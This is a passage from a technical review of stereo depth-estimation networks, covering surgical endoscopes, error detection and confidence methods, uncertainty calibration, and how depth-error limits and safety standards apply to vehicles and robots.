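STTR's error is five times as large when the test includes hidden pixels, probably because it outputs a disparity of zero for them. For PSMNet, AANet and LEAStereo, most of the improvement came from the second step. PSMNet's error after correction still varied by about 8 mm between images, so the method did not fix every bad map. Yang and colleagues say that the method works without spoiling correct disparities only if the network already performs fairly well on unfamiliar images.

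The smoothness rule suits the surface of an organ, but at the edge of an instrument, where depth does change abruptly, it could replace correct disparities with wrong ones. SERV-CT's 16 image pairs are too few to show how often the correction would fail in an operation.

### When calibration is missing or changes

Surgeons change the zoom and focus during an operation, and both can alter the calibration. If the software keeps the old focal length, tissue at 80 mm appears at 76 mm after a 5% increase and at 84 mm after a 5% decrease. Misaligned cameras also cause depth errors. A yaw error of 0.05 degrees would misplace tissue at 80 mm by 1.2 mm, compared with about 4 m for a car at 50 m viewed with KITTI's cameras.

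Sharifian and colleagues point out that calibration is impractical to repeat routinely in an operating room, and that endoscopes differ from ordinary stereo cameras by design. Manufacturers shift the two image sensors sideways so that tissue about 5 cm away is comfortable to view on a three-dimensional display. In the raw images, the disparity is therefore

d = fB / Z + (c_L − c_R),

where c_L and c_R are the horizontal positions of the optical centres in the left and right images. With the illustrative endoscope, tissue at 50 mm would normally have a disparity of 90 pixels. If the shift reduces this to zero, tissue at 80 mm has a disparity of −34 pixels, a value that most stereo networks never consider.

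On SCARED's raw still images, FoundationStereo's mean depth error rose from 0.97 mm to 48.5 mm. MSDESIS also failed, with an error of 38 mm, despite being trained on surgical data. RAFT, an optical flow network that can match points in any direction, had an error of only 2.9 mm. The main problem was therefore the geometry of the raw images rather than the unfamiliar tissue.

To fix this, the team gave rendered training images the same geometry. When a camera turns or its sensor shifts while its lens stays in place, a two-dimensional warp can reproduce the change in the image exactly, without depth information. For each Scene Flow pair, the program simulated turning both cameras by small random angles based on measurements from da Vinci recordings. It then shifted the right image by up to 100 pixels and changed the true disparities by the same amount.

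After this training, RAFT-Stereo and IGEV++, a successor to IGEV-Stereo, both had an error of 1.33 mm on the raw images. On calibrated images their errors were 1.07 and 1.01 mm, about the same as before. But Sharifian and colleagues used SCARED's known calibration to calculate distances from the raw images. In an operation without calibration, the network's disparities could not be converted into millimetres.

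The team argues that relative depth is enough for tasks such as avoiding collisions. It can be used to detect contact, because an instrument tip and the tissue directly beneath it have the same disparity when they touch, whatever the calibration. But it is not enough to keep the tip 2 mm away from an artery. The experiment compared well-calibrated images with raw ones, so it did not test a calibration that starts out correct and drifts during an operation.

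### Scoring one network against another

Because true depth is scarce, some researchers use a network's output as the reference. iMED has the most varied tissue of the datasets above, and two stereo endoscopes recorded each scene from different positions. But Bonilla and colleagues list its depth as inferred by an existing stereo model, and they derive its three-dimensional surfaces from that depth. They also use the dataset to compare four methods that estimate depth from a single image.

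If the stereo model's depth is the reference for that comparison, the scores measure agreement with the stereo model, not accuracy, and can't reveal its mistakes. Suppose a fold of tissue is 60 mm away and glare leads the stereo model to put it at 66 mm. A single-image network that estimates 61 mm is off by only 1 mm but is scored as off by 5 mm, while one that estimates 66 mm gets a perfect score despite being off by 6 mm.

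The two kinds of network may also make the same mistakes. FoundationStereo, for example, takes features from the single-image model Depth Anything V2, so a test that used FoundationStereo as its reference could favour Depth Anything V2 and related models. This matters for one of iMED's main findings, that large general-purpose models often do better than models trained for surgery. The objection applies only to the depth results, and the finding also covers other tasks, such as matching points between views.

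*SurgCUT3R* (2026), which describes a method for reconstructing surgical scenes from video, reports a similar problem. The researchers generated their own reference depth for StereoMIS, which they warn may bias the results. They call for tests on moving scenes with measured depth.

iMED's second endoscope could provide a partly independent check. It was on average 2.6 cm from the first and pointed in a direction that differed by 19 degrees, so a bright reflection would fall on different tissue. If the depth maps from the two endoscopes disagreed, at least one of them would be wrong. The check could not detect errors much smaller than the uncertainty in the endoscopes' relative position, which is between 0.6 and 1.9 mm.

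### Smoke, blood and repeating patterns

Psychogyios et al., Yang et al., and Sharifian et al. do not report testing how the amount of smoke, blood or glare affects depth estimates, though Psychogyios et al. list removing smoke from images as future work. Such a test would be fairly easy on dead tissue. For smoke, researchers could scan the surface in clear air, fix the endoscope in place, and record the depth error as the smoke thickens.

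The deliberate attacks in the previous two sections involved road scenes, drones and everyday objects, so their success rates do not apply directly to endoscopes. An attacker would also find it hard to place a printed patch inside a patient. However, surgeons place repeating patterns there when they use woven gauze or hernia mesh. Suppose a mesh has holes 1.5 mm apart and lies 80 mm from the illustrative endoscope. A network that matched each hole to its neighbour in the other image would estimate the distance as 60 mm or 120 mm. The error is this large because the hole spacing is a third of the baseline.

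### What a depth error does in each use

When the software displays a measurement, a small depth error causes only a small error in that measurement. A length measured across the image is proportional to the estimated depth, so a depth estimate that is 2% too large makes a 30 mm opening in the abdominal wall measure 30.6 mm. The surgeon can check the result against an instrument of known size.

An overlay, which draws a tumour or blood vessel from an earlier scan onto the live picture, is harder to check because the structure lies beneath the surface. The software fits the scan to thousands of depth estimates, so random errors largely cancel, but a calibration error remains because it shifts all the estimates together. If it moves the drawn tumour 3 mm along the line of sight, the overlay looks almost the same on the screen, but the surgeon may cut too deep or not deep enough.

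Depth estimates must be more accurate when software uses them to limit instrument motion. Suppose the software is set to stop an instrument 3 mm above an artery. If it overestimates the artery's depth by 2.5 mm, about the mean error of the better networks on SCARED's test videos, the real gap is 0.5 mm. An underestimate stops the instrument too early, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. When a robot grasps or sews by itself, the surgeon may have no chance to correct either error before the instrument touches the tissue.

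### A robot that picks up needles

*Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (Lin, Li and Au, 2025) uses stereo depth to automate grasping with a da Vinci research robot. The IGEV-Stereo network estimates the depth of the scene, and a second network tracks the outlines of the gripper and the target after a user clicks on them in the first image. A program combines the depth and outlines into a small picture. A control network trained in simulation uses this picture to select the next movement about once a second.

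The team tested the robot only on silicone models and on a pig's stomach outside the body. On a flat silicone surface, it picked up a 20 mm needle in 70% of 20 attempts. On the stomach, it succeeded in 65%, and in 55% when the needle lay partly in blood. It grasped gauze in 95% of attempts and stomach tissue in 55%. With 20 attempts, a success rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 85%, and the drop when blood was present represents two more failures.

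Lin and colleagues report average depth errors from 0.10 mm with the camera 50 mm above the surface to 0.49 mm at 200 mm. They measured these errors by laying a ruler flat under the camera and comparing the calculated spacing of its marks with the true spacing. This method is a weak test of the calculated distance from the camera to the ruler. If every depth were 2% too large, marks 10 mm apart would appear 10.2 mm apart, an error of 0.2 mm, but a ruler 200 mm from the camera would appear 4 mm too far away.

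The robot can tolerate some errors of this kind because it locates the gripper relative to the needle in the same depth map. In training, the team also varied the camera's distance by up to 10 mm without providing the change as input to the control network. The success rates therefore do not show that the depth was accurate, and they do not separate depth errors from mistakes in tracking the outlines or moving the arm.

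Relative depth is less reliable as a safeguard. To protect the tissue, the software raises the gripper 30 mm if it gets too low relative to the needle. Both heights come from the stereo depth map. If glare or blood makes the needle appear 3 mm too low while the gripper's height is correct, the gripper can descend 3 mm further before the safeguard acts.

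## Detecting wrong depth while the system is running

A car, drone or surgical robot has no true depth to compare with the network's output, so it must detect errors from indirect signs. The two images may give conflicting matches, the matching scores may be ambiguous, or another sensor may measure a different distance. Software often turns such signs into a confidence estimate, a value for each pixel that is meant to show how much to trust its disparity.

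### Matching in both directions

Left-right consistency compares the disparity map of the left image with that of the right. If a left pixel in column *x* has a disparity of d_L, its match lies in column *x* − d_L of the right image. The check computes

difference = | d_L(x) − d_R(x − d_L(x)) |

and rejects the pixel if the difference exceeds a limit such as 1 pixel. Most networks output only the left map. The usual workaround, according to Knott, Luvizon and colleagues (2026), in *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection*, is to mirror the two images, swap them and run the network again. This doubles the computing time, so FoundationStereo would need about a second for an image pair that normally takes it half a second.

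The left-right consistency check rejects many correct disparities next to the edges of objects. Suppose an object with a disparity of 40 pixels hides part of a background with a disparity of 8 from the right camera. A hidden background pixel in the left image, even with the correct disparity, maps to a point on the object in the right image, so the two disparities differ by 32 pixels. Knott and colleagues found that FoundationStereo's two disparity maps disagreed by more than 1 pixel at 9.9% of pixels on Middlebury, but at only 2.0% of the pixels that both cameras could see.

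The left and right disparity maps can also agree and both be wrong. Knott and colleagues developed an add-on that feeds the disagreement between the maps back into the network at each refinement step and trains it to make them agree. On Booster, the indoor dataset with glass and mirrors, the add-on reduced disagreement from 7.9% to 3.6% of pixels compared with the same extra training without it, but the share of disparities wrong by more than 2 pixels hardly changed, from 9.27% to 9.24%. Even if every remaining disagreement marked a wrong disparity, the check would now miss about three-fifths of the errors. Training a network to be consistent can therefore make left-right consistency less useful for detecting errors.

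### Matching scores and learned confidence

In a network's cost volume, a single tall, narrow peak in a pixel's scores suggests a clear match, while a flat curve or several peaks suggest an ambiguous one. Software can measure the height of the peak, the ratio between the two best candidates, or the spread of the whole distribution. For example, if a pixel has a probability of one half at a disparity of 8 pixels and one half at 40, the standard deviation is 16 pixels.

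The choice of measure matters. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Guided Adaptive Warping for Robust and Efficient Stereo Matching*, calculate

U = 1 − sigmoid( Σ (mean score − score)² ),

where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises towards 1. Their network searches more widely where *U* is high, which helped to reduce the error of a small version on Middlebury from 13.0% to 11.9%. *U* is high when all the scores are similar, as on a blank wall. But suppose there are nine candidates, one with a score of 3 and the rest with 0. The sum is 8. If three candidates score 3, as on a striped surface, the sum is 18 and *U* is even lower. As a warning, this measure would treat three equally good matches as more certain than one.

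A network can also learn to predict its own error. *Confidence Inference for Focused Learning in Stereo Matching* (2018) starts from the fact that training on absolute error implicitly assumes the same spread of errors at every pixel. If the network instead outputs a spread *b* for each pixel, the corresponding training loss is

|error| / b + ln b.

For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 3.3 if *b* is 0.5, 1.7 if *b* is 2, and 2.3 if *b* is 8. Training therefore pushes *b* towards the typical error for each kind of pixel, without separate confidence labels. However, the network learns which kinds of pixel were difficult in training, and other kinds may be difficult in use.

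Another approach is to train several networks on different samples of the data and measure how much their disparities vary. Outputs of 7.6, 7.7 and 7.9 pixels would be more trustworthy than 4, 8 and 30. However, networks with similar designs and training data can make the same mistake. The patterns that Liu and colleagues' PatchHunter search found for one network also caused errors in another in 60% of pairings.

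A single-image depth model can provide a further check on stereo disparity. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Disparity Confidence Estimation into Relative Depth Prior-Guided Unsupervised Stereo Matching*, compare each pixel with its neighbours in both the stereo disparity map and the single-image depth map. The pixel's confidence is the share of neighbours for which the two maps agree on which pixel is closer and show a similar change between them. If a network shifts a whole striped surface by one stripe, the order of depths within the surface stays the same, so the check would flag only pixels near its edges. The single-image model is Depth Anything V2, which also supplies FoundationStereo's features, so the two models could share an error.

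### Earlier frames and other sensors

When a vehicle drives straight towards a stationary object, the measured distance should shrink by the distance travelled. The striped lorry appears twice as far away as it is. If the vehicle approaches it at 80 km/h, the true distance falls from 50 m to 28 m in one second, but the measured distance falls from 100 m to 56 m. If the lorry is known to be stationary, software can detect the error because the measured distance fell by twice the distance travelled. Otherwise, the software could mistake the lorry for a vehicle approaching at 80 km/h. In either case, the time to impact estimated at the start of that second would be correct, at 2.25 seconds, because the error doubles both the distance and the closing speed.

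Agreement between successive frames is weak evidence that the depth is correct if the cause of an error would persist. A scratched lens or a camera turned out of alignment affects every frame, and the network is likely to repeat a mistake when the view barely changes.

Lidar, which times the return of a laser pulse, can be used to check stereo depth because it does not depend on stereo matching or on the alignment of the two cameras. The check must allow for ordinary stereo errors. With KITTI's cameras, a typical disparity error of half a pixel gives a depth error of 3.2 m at 50 m, so a threshold three times that size would ignore differences below 9.6 m. This would catch the striped lorry but miss the 4 m error from a camera that has turned by 0.05 degrees. Averaging over many objects could reveal the turn, because all the distances would be wrong in the same direction.

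Lidar can also miss obstacles. Beams spaced 0.4 degrees apart are 35 cm apart at 50 m, so a thin post can fall between them. Both lidar and stereo cameras can fail on clear glass, and lidar performs poorly in bad weather. Radar copes better with fog but locates objects less precisely from side to side. When two sensors disagree, the software has to decide which one is wrong. Using the nearer distance is cautious, but a falsely short reading from either sensor can then cause unnecessary braking.

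In robotic surgery, software can partly check stereo depth by comparing the instrument tip's estimated depth with its position from the robot's joint sensors. This does not check the tissue beside the tip, where glare or blood may have caused an error.

### Ranking errors and stating their size

A sparsification curve shows how well a confidence estimate ranks errors. The tester removes the least certain pixels a few at a time and recalculates the error of those that remain. If the estimate is good, the error falls quickly. The ideal curve comes from removing the pixels with the largest true errors first. The area between the two curves is called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), and it is zero when the ranking is perfect.

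Calibration concerns the size of the errors. An estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that intervals labelled 95% contain the true disparity at 95% of pixels. *Robust Confidence Intervals in Stereo Matching using Possibility Theory* (2024) similarly distinguishes confidence in a match from the possible size of its error. If a doubtful match has only a few candidates, all close together, choosing the wrong one would cause only a small error.

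In the following example, the ranking is perfect but the stated errors are much too small.

| Pixel | Stated error | True error | Mean true error of this pixel and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 px | 0.4 px | 0.4 px |
| B | 0.2 px | 0.8 px | 0.6 px |
| C | 0.3 px | 1.2 px | 0.8 px |
| D | 0.4 px | 1.6 px | 1.0 px |
| E | 0.5 px | 2.0 px | 1.2 px |

Removing pixels from the bottom reduces the mean error as fast as possible, so the AUSE is zero, but every error is four times its stated size. Suppose pixel E has a predicted disparity of 7.8 pixels with KITTI's cameras. A planner that relied on the stated error would place an obstacle there between 47 m and 53 m away, but the obstacle could be 40 m away.

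### Uncertainty from the image and from unfamiliarity

Data uncertainty comes from conditions such as fog, noise and blank surfaces, which leave the correct disparity uncertain however much the network has learned. A better view or another sensor can reduce it. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in the network's training, and can be reduced by adding training examples of the right kind or avoided by keeping the machine out of unfamiliar places.

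Cai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Disparity Uncertainty for Robust and Efficient Stereo Matching*, estimate data uncertainty and model uncertainty separately using Bayes risk, the expected error of the best possible predictor. For a given input, that predictor would output the average true disparity, so its expected squared error would be the variance of the true disparity. This variance is the data uncertainty. Model uncertainty is the network's expected squared error beyond that variance.

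One stereo network, based on GwcNet, divides disparities from 0 to 64 pixels into 64 bins and outputs a probability for each. It is trained to predict whether the true disparity lies below each bin boundary. The mean of the distribution is the predicted disparity, and the variance is the estimated data uncertainty. If bins at 10, 11 and 12 pixels each have a probability of one third, the mean is 11 and the variance is 0.67. If nearly all the probability is at 11, the mean is the same but the variance is close to zero.

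To estimate model uncertainty, the method compares the network's features for a pixel with those it stored from training. The estimate is

U_m = 2 × √( (2/π) × (C/N) × σ²/p ),

where *C* is a constant, *N* the number of training examples, σ² the local variance and *p* the density of training examples with similar features. If similar examples are 100 times as rare, the estimate is 10 times as large. The method can fail if the network gives an unfamiliar scene familiar features, as it might for a reflection of a car in a wet road. Cai and colleagues add the two uncertainties together, but as published the variance is in square pixels and *U_m* is in pixels. The total can rank pixels but does not directly give the size of an error.

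The next table gives AUSE, divided by the mean disparity error, and the percentage of true disparities inside the 95% interval. The networks were trained on limited data from each dataset. SEDNet is an earlier network that learns the distribution of its errors.

| Method | KITTI | Virtual KITTI | Scene Flow | DrivingStereo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GwcNet, variance of its scores | 0.324; 89.3% | 0.384; 81.8% | 0.348; 76.5% | 0.296; 84.3% |
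| GwcNet, with repeated retraining | 0.315; 90.4% | 0.381; 90.7% | 0.291; 78.1% | 0.264; 86.6% |
| SEDNet | 0.232; 94.0% | 0.311; 95.2% | 0.243; 83.7% | 0.212; 91.0% |
| Bayes-risk method | 0.191; 94.1% | 0.260; 96.3% | 0.203; 91.5% | 0.196; 90.7% |

The Bayes-risk method ranked errors best on all four datasets. Its intervals were too narrow on DrivingStereo, where 9.3% of true disparities fell outside them instead of the intended 5%. In a separate test on Scene Flow, estimating model uncertainty took one minute, compared with 12 hours for repeated retraining, which ranked errors slightly better.

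Cai and colleagues also increased the share of KITTI images used for training. Model uncertainty fell, while data uncertainty stayed roughly constant once the share exceeded 30%, as expected if the method separates the two. But the test images came from the same kinds of scene as the training images, so the results do not show whether the warning works in unfamiliar places. They also marked areas with large errors but low uncertainty. With KITTI's cameras, the 64-pixel disparity limit excludes everything nearer than about 6 m.

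### Confidence on unfamiliar scenes

Poggi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the confidence of stereo matching in a deep-learning era*, tested dozens of confidence measures on GANet, a network trained only on Scene Flow. The table gives the percentage of pixels in error, averaged over smaller and smaller subsets of the most confident pixels. A pixel counts as an error if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels on KITTI or 1 pixel on the other datasets. LAF and MPN are separate networks that the team trained on 20 KITTI 2012 image pairs to predict confidence.

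| How the pixels were ranked | KITTI 2015 | Middlebury | ETH3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.0 | 28.6 | 10.8 |
| Left-right consistency | 8.1 | 25.4 | 9.9 |
| Score of the best match | 4.3 | 13.5 | 3.7 |
| LAF | 2.6 | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| MPN | 4.4 | 26.6 | 12.7 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.0 |

LAF detected wrong depths better than the simple matching score on road scenes, but the matching score did better on Middlebury and ETH3D. MPN did worse than random on ETH3D, so discarding the pixels it was least confident about would tend to discard good ones. Left-right consistency ranked 32nd of 47 hand-designed measures. This may be partly because the test used whole-pixel disparities, so many pixels had a left-right difference of exactly zero and the check could not rank them against each other.

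A rise in uncertainty can indicate an unfamiliar place. Knowles (2020), in *Toward robust deep stereo networks*, trained a network to estimate data uncertainty and found the estimate useful for detecting images from new environments. The two kinds of uncertainty are therefore harder to separate in practice than in theory.

Knott and colleagues' newer tests used five datasets that were not in the training data. The table shows how often FoundationStereo's two maps disagreed by more than 1 pixel and how often its disparities were wrong. A disparity counts as wrong if its error is above 2 pixels on Middlebury and Booster, or above 1 pixel on ETH3D. For KITTI, the table uses the D1 error measure.

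| | Middlebury | ETH3D | KITTI 2012 | KITTI 2015 | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps disagree | 9.9% | 5.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| Disparity wrong | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 10.7% |

Errors were about four times as common on Booster as on KITTI 2012, but disagreement was less common. A robot therefore could not detect that it had entered a room full of glass by counting disagreements. On ETH3D, most of the rejected disparities must have been accurate to within a pixel.

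Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Dense Matching Uncertainty Is Not Just Local Confidence*, studied matching between ordinary photographs rather than stereo pairs. They fitted an error model with nine parameters on one dataset and used it unchanged on others. It predicted more gross errors on harder datasets, and the geometry calculated from the matches improved. These results are encouraging, but better geometry does not prove that the predicted error rates were correct.

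### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction converts a rough uncertainty score into an interval with a guaranteed rate of success. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) describes it for a depth sensor that projects stripes onto a surface. The method needs a calibration set of examples with known depth that the network did not train on. For each example, the software divides the true error by the uncertainty score *s*. It sorts these ratios and picks a value *q* high enough to cover the required share. The interval for a new disparity is then

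predicted disparity ± q × s.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, *q* is the 90th smallest ratio. If the new example comes from the same source, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The score does not have to be calibrated beforehand. In the five-pixel example every ratio is 4, so *q* would be 4 and the corrected errors would be exactly right.

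The conformal coverage guarantee requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable (*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, 2025). Their order must carry no information, so the new example is no more likely to be difficult than the others. Rain breaks this condition if the calibration images are all dry. Suppose the ratios of error to uncertainty score follow a Laplace distribution, for which 90% have a magnitude below 2.3 times the average magnitude. If rain doubles every error but leaves the uncertainty scores unchanged, the intervals keep the same width but contain only 68% of the true disparities instead of 90%, and nothing in the output reveals the drop.

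Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across pixels. Suppose pedestrians occupy 2% of the pixels. If the intervals contain the true value for 91% of the other pixels but only 41% of the pedestrian pixels, the overall rate is still 90%. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be wrong together, so a million pixels from ten scenes provide far less evidence than a million separate scenes.

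### Confident errors

Repeating patterns and blank surfaces can both produce a wrong disparity with high confidence. On a striped surface, the left and right disparity maps can agree on the wrong stripe. Checking for a second match that is almost as good could reveal the ambiguity, but Poggi and colleagues found that the ratio of the two best local matches ranked GANet's errors worse than random. They suggest that soft-argmin, the averaging step in the network's training, forces the final scores towards a single peak.

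On a blank surface, a network fills in depth from context, and its final scores may peak sharply at the guessed depth even though the images contained little evidence for it. The raw matching scores, before any filtering, should still be flat. An alarm based on low texture alone would be a poor substitute for checking those raw scores. Poggi and colleagues found that measures based only on the image were often worse than random, since a network can often fill in plain areas correctly.

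Hoang and colleagues identify a related problem in methods that choose a rough match and then refine it nearby. The refinement can be very precise around the wrong match. To account for this, they combine a narrow distribution for small errors with a wide one for gross mismatches. Suppose the typical refinement error is 0.3 pixels. The narrow distribution alone would predict an error above 3 pixels at about one pixel in 22,000. If 5% of matches are to the wrong place, with a typical error of 20 pixels, the true rate is 4.3%. RAFT-Stereo also refines its estimate from nearby scores, so a confidence value based only on its last few corrections could have the same fault.

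The next table compares the checks on three confident errors. The entries follow from how each check works and are not measured detection rates.

| Check | Match to the wrong stripe | Wrong guess on a blank surface | Camera turned by 0.05° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right consistency | Misses it if both maps choose the same stripe | Catches it only if the two guesses differ | Misses it |
| Raw matching scores | Can show several equal peaks | Can show a flat curve | Misses it |
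| Learned confidence | Depends on similar training examples | Depends on similar training examples | Misses it |
| Several networks | Catches it if they choose different stripes | Catches it if their guesses differ | Misses it |
| Earlier frames | Can catch it if the object is known to be stationary | Can catch it if the guess does not change correctly with movement | Can catch it over a long approach |
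| Lidar or radar | Catches it if the sensor detects the surface | Catches it if the sensor detects the surface | Catches it over many points |

A third camera could also reveal a match to the wrong stripe, because the false distance depends on the baseline. The railings 5 m away in the earlier example could appear at 3.9 m with KITTI's baseline but at 2.2 m with the mobile robot's, so two camera pairs with these baselines would give different distances.

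### Responding to a warning

The simplest response is to slow down, as Cai and colleagues suggest for a car in fog. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 50 m from 88 km/h. If its depth estimates are reliable only to 20 m, it should travel no faster than 56 km/h.

The software can also plan for the nearest plausible distance. If a disparity of 7.8 pixels could be wrong by 3 pixels, an obstacle that appears to be 50 m away might be at 36 m, and the car should brake for that distance. In the endoscope example, an uncertainty of one pixel at 80 mm would mean stopping the instrument about 1.4 mm earlier. These margins help only if the stated uncertainty is large enough to cover the actual error.

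Switching to another sensor preserves more of the machine's abilities than stopping or handing control to a person, if the same conditions have not disabled that sensor too. Handing over control takes time, and a car at 80 km/h travels 22 m each second. A surgeon at the controls can usually respond sooner, so the system might hide an overlay or pause an automatic movement. Stopping can also be unsafe, because a car may have traffic close behind it and a needle may already be in the tissue.

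False alarms limit how sensitive a check can be. If a system processes 20 image pairs a second and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of them, it produces 72 false alarms an hour. If one pair in 10,000 contains a dangerous error and the check catches 95% of these, only about 9% of its alarms are real. Requiring three alarms in a row removes many false ones but delays the warning by a tenth of a second, in which a vehicle at 80 km/h travels 2.2 m. Drivers and surgeons may learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, and an attacker could trigger the alarm to stop the vehicle.

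### Missing depth is not free space

When a check rejects a disparity, the software has no depth for that pixel. If it leaves the point out of its three-dimensional map, an obstacle can disappear. A robot in front of a glass door might correctly reject the doubtful depth and then drive into the door because it is missing from the map. The zeros that STTR outputs for hidden pixels can have the same effect.

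A map needs to distinguish occupied, free and unknown space. A place counts as free only if the system has reliably measured a surface further away along the same line of sight. Some methods, such as semi-global matching, can fill gaps in the depth image from neighbouring pixels. This makes the image complete but hides which depths were not measured, unless the software marks the filled values.

A robot that treated all unknown space as an obstacle would often be unable to move, because every object hides something behind it. The urgent gaps are those in the machine's path and within its stopping distance. The car that takes 41 m to stop from 80 km/h needs that much known free space ahead, but less than 3 m at 20 km/h. In surgery, the equivalent is a missing patch over an artery. The software must keep the instrument away from that patch even though it no longer has a depth for the boundary.

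## What evidence would justify use in vehicles and mobile robots

An argument that a stereo network is safe enough for a car or robot has to start from a possible accident and work back to the depth error that would cause it, rather than start from a benchmark score.

### From a collision to a limit in pixels

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle covers 10 m if half a second passes between the exposure of the images and the start of braking. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20² / (2 × 6), or 33.3 m, so the car needs 43.3 m to stop.

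Suppose the software starts to brake when the measured distance falls to 50 m. If that measurement is 10% too large, the obstacle is really 45.5 m away, and the car stops about 2 m short of it. An overestimate of 10% is therefore close to the most that this design can tolerate. For an obstacle at a true distance *Z* and a permitted overestimate *r* (here 0.1), the depth formula gives

largest disparity error = (fB / Z) × r / (1 + r).

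With KITTI's cameras, the limit is 0.71 pixels for an obstacle at 50 m. The table shows the same calculation for other speeds and for the mobile robot, which has a 12 cm baseline and brakes more gently, at 1 m/s².

| Machine and speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance to the obstacle | Largest disparity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 15 m | 2.4 px |
| Car, 20 m/s | 43.3 m | 50 m | 0.71 px |
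| Car, 30 m/s | 90 m | 105 m | 0.34 px |
| Robot, 2 m/s | 3 m | 3.5 m | 2.2 px |

The 0.71-pixel limit has to cover every source of error, including the cameras. A yaw error of 0.05 degrees uses up 0.63 pixels, which leaves 0.08 for the network. A requirement for the network is therefore of little use without requirements for how the cameras are mounted and recalibrated.

The limit also applies to the obstacle rather than the whole image, where a mean can hide an error on an entire car. At this distance, errors about four times the limit still pass under D1. A better score would record, for each approach to an obstacle, the distance the planner acted on and whether it was more than 10% too large. False obstacles need a separate limit, such as a maximum number of unnecessary braking events per 1,000 km.

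A fixed limit on depth error in metres doesn't work well for stereo. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier example of a requirement that software locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. With KITTI's cameras, a disparity error of 1.9 pixels is enough to overestimate the distance by 50 cm at 10 m, compared with 0.5 pixels at 20 m and only 0.08 pixels at 50 m. A car that only has to stop in time does not need 50 cm accuracy at 50 m, though it might need it at 10 m if it has to steer around the pedestrian.

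### From a wrong frame to a crash rate

One bad depth map rarely causes a crash. At 20 image pairs a second, the car moves 1 m between frames. If braking is already due 45.5 m from an obstacle and the depth is badly wrong for the next two frames, the car can still stop in the remaining 43.5 m. If the depth is wrong for three frames, the car hits the obstacle at about 12 km/h. The danger is therefore a run of three or more bad frames when braking is due.

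Salay and colleagues call such a run of errors, together with the traffic situation that makes it dangerous, a hazardous misperception pattern. Their method sets a maximum probability for crashes caused by misperception and divides it among these patterns. For each pattern, the developer estimates how often the situation arises and how often the network produces the run of errors, with separate estimates for conditions that affect perception, such as rain.

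As an illustration, suppose a car has to brake for a stopped vehicle once every 100 km. Its depth estimate fails in one of 100,000 approaches in fair weather and one of 1,000 in heavy rain, and 5% of approaches take place in heavy rain. The overall failure rate is

0.95 / 100,000 + 0.05 / 1,000 ≈ 0.00006,

or one in 17,000 approaches, which means a crash every 1.7 million km. Heavy rain accounts for 84% of the risk. If the car did not drive in heavy rain, it would crash about a sixth as often, while a better network in fair weather would hardly help. To crash only once in 100 million km, it could fail in just one of a million approaches.

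Many safety arguments don't show how a network's errors affect a vehicle's crash rate. Salay and colleagues criticise an earlier template for this. It sets a limit on a vehicle's crash rate and states that a detector finds 87% of traffic lights, but it doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

### What the standards require

Several standards apply to a stereo component, and they divide the subject by the cause of the danger.

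| Document | Edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Danger from faults in a car's electronics or software |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Danger when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Both kinds of danger where a road vehicle uses AI |
| UL 4600 | First published in 2020 | The safety case for a whole autonomous product |
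| IEC TS 61496-4-3 | Second edition, September 2022 | Fixed stereo devices that stop a machine when a person comes near |

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken camera cable or a corrupted memory cell. The developer rates each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. A higher rating brings stricter requirements, and removing the driver tends to raise the rating. According to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), the standard requires independent safety mechanisms that detect a sufficient share of dangerous failures. One such mechanism can be a monitor that detects a failure and switches the vehicle to a safe state.

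A network that matches a reflection in a wet road has no fault in this sense, because it computes what its weights specify. ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger. Developers classify driving situations as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous, then reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) points out that neither standard mentions neural networks.

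ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills part of this gap. It covers requirements, the quality and completeness of training data, architectural safeguards, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as a complement to the other two. Which standards a developer needs depends on the function. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a network that estimates a battery's charge, because that system has no complex sensors. A stereo network relies on cameras, so it would need all three.

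UL 4600 requires developers to justify every safety claim, and it lists adversarial weaknesses among the problems of neural networks. But *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment* compares the standards and concludes that even together they do not fully cover the limitations of these networks. None of the vehicle documents gives a maximum disparity error, so developers have to derive one from the hazard.

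### The one standard written for stereo

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022) comes closest to a direct test of stereo depth. It applies to devices that monitor the space around a dangerous machine and stop the machine when a person enters. The device must respond to a test object, still or moving, anywhere in its detection zone. The test objects are black, grey, white and retro-reflective, and some tests add interfering light or repeating structures in the background. The test designers evidently knew of the weakness to repeating patterns, which the University of Florida described in 2026 as previously overlooked.

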